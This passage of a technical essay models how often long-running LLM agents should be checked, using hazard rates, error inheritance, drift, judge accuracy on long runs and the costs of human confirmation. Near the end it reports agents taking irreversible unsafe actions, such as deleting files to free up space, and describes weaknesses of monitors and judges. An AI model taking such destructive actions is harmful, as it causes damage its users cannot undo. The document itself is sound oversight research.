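Suppose the 1% and 10% hazards apply per minute of human time, and tasks of every length are split evenly between the two kinds. The agent then completes 63% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of 20-minute tasks and 34% of 40-minute tasks. A constant hazard that matched the ten-minute figure would give 39% at 20 minutes and 15% at 40. An analyst might conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail per minute as it works, although the hazard doesn't fall during any of these tasks.

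Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape parameter of 0.53, below nearly all of Hamilton's estimates for the best models. Even when the hazard rises within every task, the hazard measured across all tasks can appear to fall if the tasks differ enough.

Repeated runs help because two attempts at the same task share its difficulty. If each task's hazard is constant, the chance that two ten-minute runs of the same task both succeed equals the chance that one 20-minute run of a task of the same kind succeeds. In the example, both chances are 47%. If the hazard rose within tasks, the second half of a long run would be riskier than a fresh ten-minute run, so two short runs would be more likely to both succeed than one long run would be to succeed.

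Zhao's mixed results on METR's data come from this comparison. It can still mislead if human time is a poor measure of difficulty, or if runs launched together share a problem such as a faulty server. Zhao concludes that resolving the question requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

### Errors that follow errors

The best evidence on inherited errors comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, by Rahman and colleagues. They collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were computer use in a terminal, 565 were software engineering and 102 were biological data analysis. The annotated dataset, TRAVERSE, includes several families of models and harnesses.

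A step counted as an error only if the agent's decision changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (Cohen's kappa 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and on where it was (0.73). The software and computer-use runs also have a label for every step.

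In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

The researchers then had a language model judge whether each of 6,967 mistakes was fresh or followed from an earlier one. Fresh errors made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run but only 39% in the last third. These labels are less certain than the human ones, since two models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.64).

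Because the share of fresh errors falls, anyone who counts every late mistake as a new failure will overestimate how much the agent has deteriorated. The share can fall without fresh errors becoming rarer. If the total number of mistakes per step rose by about half between the first third and the last, fresh errors would be equally common in both.

Some of the contrast between 3.0% and 40.4% could also come from mixing good and bad runs, since steps that follow an error are more likely to belong to bad runs. In the example with 1% and 10% runs, a step is wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 9.2% after a wrong one, even though no error causes another. To reach 58.1% by mixing alone, about a fifth of runs would have to go wrong at more than half of their steps. Nearly all of those runs would make their first mistake within three steps, but first mistakes in TRAVERSE are spread over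 a wide range of steps. Inheritance is therefore the more plausible explanation for most of the contrast.

### How far inheritance can raise the error rate

A two-state chain shows what these figures imply for a whole run. Each step is either correct or wrong. Let $a$ be the chance of an error after a correct step and $b$ the chance after a wrong one, with neither changing during the run. If $q_t$ is the share of runs with an error at step $t$, then

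$$q_{t+1} = a(1-q_t) + b\,q_t.$$

At the start there is no earlier error, so $q_1 = a$. The solution is

$$q_t = \frac{a}{1-b+a}\left(1-(b-a)^t\right).$$

The last factor approaches 1 quickly, and the error rate levels off at $a/(1-b+a)$.

| Step | Error rate, software engineering | Error rate, computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 10.8% |
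| 10 | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The error rate in computer use more than doubles without any ageing, but nearly all of the rise happens in the first five steps. A rate that climbs slowly over hundreds of steps, as in Serval's experiment, must have another cause.

The chance of a new error after correct work is the useful figure for scheduling checks. It is constant in this chain, which favours even spacing. An owner who used the overall error rate for computer use (11.2%) instead of the rate after correct work (5.3%) would overestimate the hazard about twofold. As in the classic model, that adds little to the expected cost, but an owner who mistook the early rise in errors for ageing could keep scheduling checks more and more often.

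However, the chain's memory is too short to explain the whole fall in TRAVERSE. In a 30-step run, the chain predicts that the share of errors that come straight after a correct step will fall from 64% in the first ten steps to 60% in the last ten for software, and from 48% to 42% for computer use. The fall in TRAVERSE is much larger, from 58% to 39%. The judging model could trace a mistake to one made many steps earlier, even if the steps in between were correct, whereas the chain counts such a mistake as new.

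Other results in TRAVERSE suggest that mistakes have lasting effects. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. An agent can make sensible decisions again while the files or beliefs it works from are still wrong.

Lasting effects of this kind can make the measured error rate rise slowly. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and its first mistake leaves a false belief that raises the chance to 10% for the rest of the run. Averaged over all runs, the error rate climbs from 1% at step 1 to 4.6% at step 51, 6.7% at step 101 and 8.8% at step 201, although it stays at 1% among runs with no mistake so far.

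Even spacing is still right in this case if the checks detect the false belief. If they detect only its symptoms, the agent will keep producing new symptoms, and more frequent checks of the same kind won't remove the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues) reports that an agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of 95 failed runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The study included only failed runs, so the count leaves out successful repairs of the original fault.

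### Drifting from the usual path

A better way to separate inheritance from differences between runs is to compare steps within the same run. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. In 515 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed.

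For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models, and counted a call to any other tool as off the path. After one such call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The calculation accounted for each run's general tendency to leave the path, so a mixture of good and bad runs can't easily explain the result.

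An off-path call isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent may use an unusual tool several times in a row because one part of its solution needs it. Lee also found that agents retried the same failed tool in about 47% of error events, whether or not the run eventually succeeded, and retries would add to the pattern.

Successful and failed runs used similar tools for the first half. A clear difference appeared only at the 75% mark and grew by the end. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually and that a single early wrong turn doesn't explain their failures. But the billing agent could assume the wrong time zone and still use the same tools as a successful agent, so comparing tool use would not reveal its mistake.

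The measured effect of one call on the next also cannot explain the late difference. If each call directly affects only the next one, the effect shrinks from 22.7 points to about 5 after two calls and 1 after three, so the drift should level off early. Another possible reason for the late difference is that successful runs reach the tools needed to finish the task, while failed runs often don't.

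If leaving the usual path does cause failures, an owner could check soon after an unusual call instead of waiting for a set step. Lee estimates from past runs that restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual path at the 75% mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This prediction assumes that a restarted agent would follow the path as closely as successful ones do.

### The same step at different ages

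An experiment could separate these explanations by having an agent attempt the same step at different points in a run, with and without earlier mistakes. Researchers would save the agent's record and files at, say, steps 10, 100 and 300, and make two versions of each saved state, one with every known mistake corrected and one with a planted mistake. The agent would attempt the step many times from each version, and a program would grade the answers.

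| If the cause is | Late step compared with early, both after clean histories | Contaminated history compared with clean, at the same age | Suitable schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between runs | No change | No change | Interval set by the task, then adjusted after each result |
| Inherited errors | No change | More errors | Even, with checks that can find the original mistake |
| Ageing | More errors | No change | Closer together as the run gets longer |
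| Harder late work | No change | No change | Closer together around the hard work |

More than one cause may operate at once. To tell harder work from differences between runs, the researchers would also have the agent repeat the task's own early and late steps from clean histories. If the late steps then went wrong more often than the identical test step did at the same age, the work itself would be harder.

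The test step would have to contain all the information it needs, or it might get harder later in a run, as Serval's duplicate test did. The clean late histories shouldn't come only from runs that happened to stay clean, because those runs would include too many easy tasks. Researchers would avoid this by using the same tasks in every condition and correcting the runs that went wrong. They would have to correct the files as well as the record, unlike Pakhomov and colleagues, who corrected only the record.

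Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in histories of simple additions, and Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent hundreds of times from points along the same failed run. Lee proposes splitting runs at the 75% mark and steering one copy back to the usual tools, which would test whether drift causes failure but not whether age does.

The full version would need about 2,300 attempts in each condition to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% rate with the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level). Each attempt is one step from a saved state, so this takes far less computation than running 2,300 complete tasks. Repeating the late attempts after a context reset would also show whether any ageing comes from the context and whether a reset reverses it.

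## What a late check costs, catches and saves

If this experiment showed that an agent becomes more error-prone as a run grows longer, the square-root rule would call for more checks late in the run, provided that a late check takes the same resources as an early one and saves as much. Neither condition is certain, and even if both hold, the tighter schedule may save too little to justify the change.

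### When costs change during a run

Let $h(t)$ be the hazard at step $t$ and $c(t)$ the cost of a check there. Let $e(t)$ be the loss for each step that the agent has to redo, which is normally the cost of one step. With $n(t)$ checks per step, the gap between checks is about $1/n(t)$, and a mistake makes the agent redo the whole gap. The expected cost per step, on top of the step itself, is

$$c(t)\,n(t) + \frac{e(t)\,h(t)}{n(t)}.$$

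This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$n(t) = \sqrt{\frac{e(t)\,h(t)}{c(t)}}.$$

When costs are constant, this is the same as the rule for machine inspections except for a factor of two inside the square root. The factor differs because the agent loses the whole gap between checks instead of half of it.

If the hazard quadruples and nothing else changes, the checking density should double. If checks also become four times as expensive, the density should stay the same, so even spacing can be right for an agent that is getting worse. If only the checks become more expensive, they should be further apart.

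### More history to read

Whether a late check takes more work than an early one depends on what the checker reads. Suppose a reviewer rereads the whole record each time, which takes as much work as two steps plus a tenth of a step for every step in the record. A check then takes as much work as 4 steps at step 20 and 12 steps at step 100. The hazard would have to triple between those points to justify keeping the checks equally spaced.

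A reviewer who reads only the work since the last passed check avoids this increase. A program that tests the result doesn't need the record. On 120 finished computer tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the application's state agreed with human verdicts on 113, while a language model that read the record and looked at screenshots agreed on 95. The work such a program does depends on how much there is to test, which may grow during a run, but not on how many steps the agent took.

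### Judges on long runs

Measurements from 2026 suggest that language models judge long runs less accurately than short ones. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label every step in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents and compared models' judgments with the labels. On the longest quarter of runs, the models were 4 to 13 percentage points less accurate at judging individual steps and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a steeper decline in finding the critical step of a failed run. The accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones, while the paper's own method stayed just above 20%.

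In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), models picked the better of two runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than guessing. That drop is probably based on few examples, because even the longest category of runs averaged only about 6,500 tokens. Many of the models also had to read both runs at once.

The effect of length is less clear in the longest runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, for *LongRCA Bench*. All six methods tested were most accurate on the shortest runs, but accuracy didn't fall steadily as runs got longer. The best method found the exact step where the failure began in 18.6% of runs in the second-longest group and 23.6% in the longest. The groups also contained different kinds of tasks, so length may not explain the differences. People found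 these runs hard too. Two annotators marking the same run chose the same step in only 40% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38%.

In most of these tests, a judge has to find one step in a long, finished record. A regular check is easier because the judge only has to decide whether the work since the last check is sound. If it isn't, the agent returns to the last check it passed, and nobody needs to find the exact mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that judges had the most trouble locating the first mistake in the longest runs, but that their ability to tell whether a run had failed didn't vary consistently with its length.

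Splitting up the record also seems to help when a judge does need to find the mistake. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one segment of a long run in full, with summaries of the rest. Accuracy fell when they removed the segmentation. The decline with length is therefore a reason not to leave everything to one long review at the end, but it doesn't show that checks need to get closer together.

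If late checks miss more mistakes, the effect on the schedule depends on why they miss them. Suppose each check has an independent chance $q$ of catching an undetected mistake. The mistake then lasts for $1/q$ gaps on average, so the best density of checks is $\sqrt{eh/(qc)}$. If $q$ falls from 80% to 40%, the owner should check 41% more often. This assumes the owner has kept the older saved states and can tell which came before the mistake.

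Zhao and colleagues show in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that repeated checks quickly lose value as the judge gets worse. If a judge passes 40% of wrong work and 90% of correct work, each independent check multiplies by 0.44 the odds that accepted work is wrong, so three checks reduce those odds more than tenfold. If the judge passes 70% of wrong work instead, the same reduction takes ten checks. When the misses aren't independent, as with the billing agent's own tests, even ten checks may not reduce the odds at all.

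False alarms don't change the best interval if every check rejects correct work with the same probability $f$, however long the gap. The agent then needs $1/(1-f)$ times as many attempts at each segment, so a 20% false alarm rate adds 25% to the total work at every spacing. The extra work can still make a check not worth using. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) proves that detectors with false alarms are of limited use against silent errors in large scientific calculations.

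### When the end is near

If checks are reliable, the amount of remaining work that an error could spoil matters only near the end of a run, when the final check is already due and an extra one may add little.

If the hazard is 2% and a check takes as much work as five steps, one more check halfway through the remaining work is worthwhile only if at least 19 steps remain. With fewer steps left, the agent should carry on to the final check. At a hazard of 8%, the threshold falls to eight steps. A rising hazard therefore justifies checking closer to the end, but there is still a final stretch where another check isn't worthwhile.

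The final check can do this job only if it can detect the mistakes a late check would have caught. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated support desk by inserting faults into correct runs. Some faults didn't change the agent's final reply. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. Given the steps and instructions to check each one, the same model flagged every such fault and none of 100 correct runs. A final check that covers only the request and reply could therefore miss a support agent that changes the wrong account but sends a normal reply.

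### Asking people to confirm

Zhou and colleagues developed a method that accounts for how all these times change when a person does the checking. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. Most people looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they usually read the steps from the beginning until they found the error, then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers call these stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing, and their model assigns each stage a separate time at each step.

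Let $V(i)$ be the shortest expected time to finish a task once a person has confirmed everything up to step $i$. If the next confirmation comes at step $j$, the expected time is

$$T(i,j) = C_j + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\,\bigl[D_{im} + F_m + R_{mj} + V(m-1)\bigr].$$

Here $C_j$ is the time to confirm the work at step $j$, $D_{im}$ the time to read steps $i+1$ to $m$ in search of the error, $F_m$ the time to correct it, and $R_{mj}$ the time the agent needs to redo steps $m$ to $j$. $P_{ij}$ is the chance that every step from $i+1$ to $j$ is correct, and $Q_{im}$ is the chance that the first error comes at step $m$. If every step is correct, the task continues from step $j$. Otherwise, the person reads up to the error and corrects it, and the agent redoes the work from there. $V(i)$ is the smallest value of $T(i,j)$ over all choices of $j$.

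Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the end of the task, which avoids trying every schedule. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules that end with a check, but only 136 pairs of $i$ and $j$.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which steps 6 to 9 had a 25% chance of error, compared with 10% before and 5% after. The best schedule put more confirmations among the error-prone steps. In another simulation of the task, confirming took 5 seconds at the first step and 12.5 seconds at the last, and the best schedule spaced confirmations further apart towards the end. This fits the square-root rule, by which the best gap is 58% longer when a check takes 2.5 times as long.

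The experiment had 48 participants and used tasks of 8, 12 or 16 steps. Each participant did every type of task twice, once with the calculated confirmations and once with a single confirmation at the end. The calculated schedule reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. People also spent 38% less time on each confirmation, because they had to think only about the most recent steps. So checks late in a long run don't have to take longer if someone has already confirmed the earlier work.

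The benefit of intermediate confirmations depended heavily on where the researchers had placed the error. They shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they made the task 4.5% slower, because the final confirmation would have caught the error soon anyway. The comparison was with a single check at the end, which makes an early error waste an unusually large amount of time, so these figures don't show that checks belong at the start.

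Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed confirmations at random. In all three types of task, their calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. This suggests that the number of checks often matters more than their exact positions, although every step within a task had the same chance of error, so there were no riskier steps to target.

### How much a tighter schedule saves

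The cost formula shows how much an owner could gain from following a rising hazard. Assume that checks are reliable, that each failed check sends the agent back to the last one it passed, and that $c$ and $e$ stay constant. With the best density at every step, the expected cost of checks and redone work is proportional to the average of $\sqrt{h}$. With the best even schedule, it is proportional to the square root of the average hazard. The ratio of the two costs is

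$$\frac{\text{mean}(\sqrt{h})}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(h)}}.$$

The next table applies this ratio to four patterns. The figures come from the formula, not from experiments with agents. The last column shows what happens if the owner uses the uneven schedule but the hazard is constant at the same average.

| Expected pattern | Saving over the best even schedule if correct | Extra cost if the hazard is constant |
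|---|---|---|
| Steady fourfold rise | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Steady tenfold rise | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Sixfold jump halfway through | 8% | 12% |
| Tenfold jump for the last fifth | 14% | 15% |

Fitting the schedule to a steadily rising hazard saves little, for two reasons. First, the best density of checks follows the square root of the hazard, so a fourfold rise in hazard only doubles it. Second, the cost changes slowly near its minimum. In the fourfold case, an even schedule is furthest from the ideal at the start of the run, where it has 58% more checks. Even there, it costs only 11% more, and for most of the run the difference is much smaller.

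A sudden jump in the hazard is different because the saving depends on how much $\sqrt{h}$ varies around its average, and $\sqrt{h}$ is not close to that average either before or after the jump. The sixfold jump resembles Serval's result for duplicate errors. None of the evidence so far establishes a tenfold jump late in ordinary agent runs.

These percentages apply only to the work of checking and redoing steps, not to the whole run. For example, a 100-step run might have a hazard that rises steadily from 0.8% to 3.2%, averaging 2%, and checks that each take as much work as five steps. With eight evenly spaced checks, the expected total is 181 units of work. Moving the checks to steps 17, 32, 45, 58, 69, 80, 90 and 100 reduces the total to 179.

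Suppose the hazard is 0.7% for the first 80 steps and 7% for the last 20. The best even schedule has an expected total of about 190 units. Making three checks in the first 80 steps and three in the last 20 reduces it to about 172. That cuts checks and redone work by 20%, more than the 14% in the table. The simple formula ignores repeated failures of the same segment, which are likely when long gaps between checks coincide with a high hazard.

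An owner who misjudges the average error rate by a factor of two loses about 6%, which is more than even a perfect response to a steady tenfold rise would gain. So an owner with limited data should first estimate the average error rate, then look for sudden jumps. A gradual trend is the least valuable thing to measure, and the table shows that responding to a false trend loses slightly more than responding to a real one gains.

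### Actions that can't be undone

All these savings apply only when redoing the work fully fixes a mistake. But an agent can send an email, publish a faulty program or delete the only copy of a file, and rollback can't reverse these actions. Many agents take them late, when the work is ready to deliver. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 75% of the unsafe actions the auditors identified were irreversible, and many came late in long runs, when agents deleted files to free up space.

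In the square-root rule, irreversible harm raises $e(t)$. Suppose the hazard stays at 2% throughout a 100-step run, but in the last 20 steps, one action in fifty does irreversible damage worth 1,000 steps of work if the agent has an undetected mistake. A mistake goes undetected for half a gap on average, so each step of the gap adds ten steps of expected damage to the one step of redone work, and $e$ rises from 1 to 11. The best checking density therefore more than triples in the last 20 steps, although the agent hasn't become any more error-prone. Checks, redone work and damage would together amount to about 16% fewer steps than under the best evenly spaced schedule.

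It would still be a poor solution. If each check takes five steps, the agent would be checked about every five steps at the end under the rule. It could act on a mistake between two checks, and the expected damage would equal about 19 steps of work per run. If the harness could recognise the dangerous actions and require a check before each, those 20 steps would need only 0.4 extra checks on average. These would take two steps of work and, if the checks were perfect, prevent all the damage.

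A check before a dangerous action is worthwhile if it takes less work than the damage multiplied by the chance of an undetected mistake. At a hazard of 2% per step, that chance is 18% after ten steps without a check. A five-step check is then worthwhile if the damage would exceed about 27 steps of work, whether the action comes at step 15 or step 95. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

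The harness first has to detect these actions, which may be hard. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the audit just mentioned. The judge also has to assess the action on its own merits, but *Aligning Agents via Planning* found that judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a run if the earlier turns had gone well.
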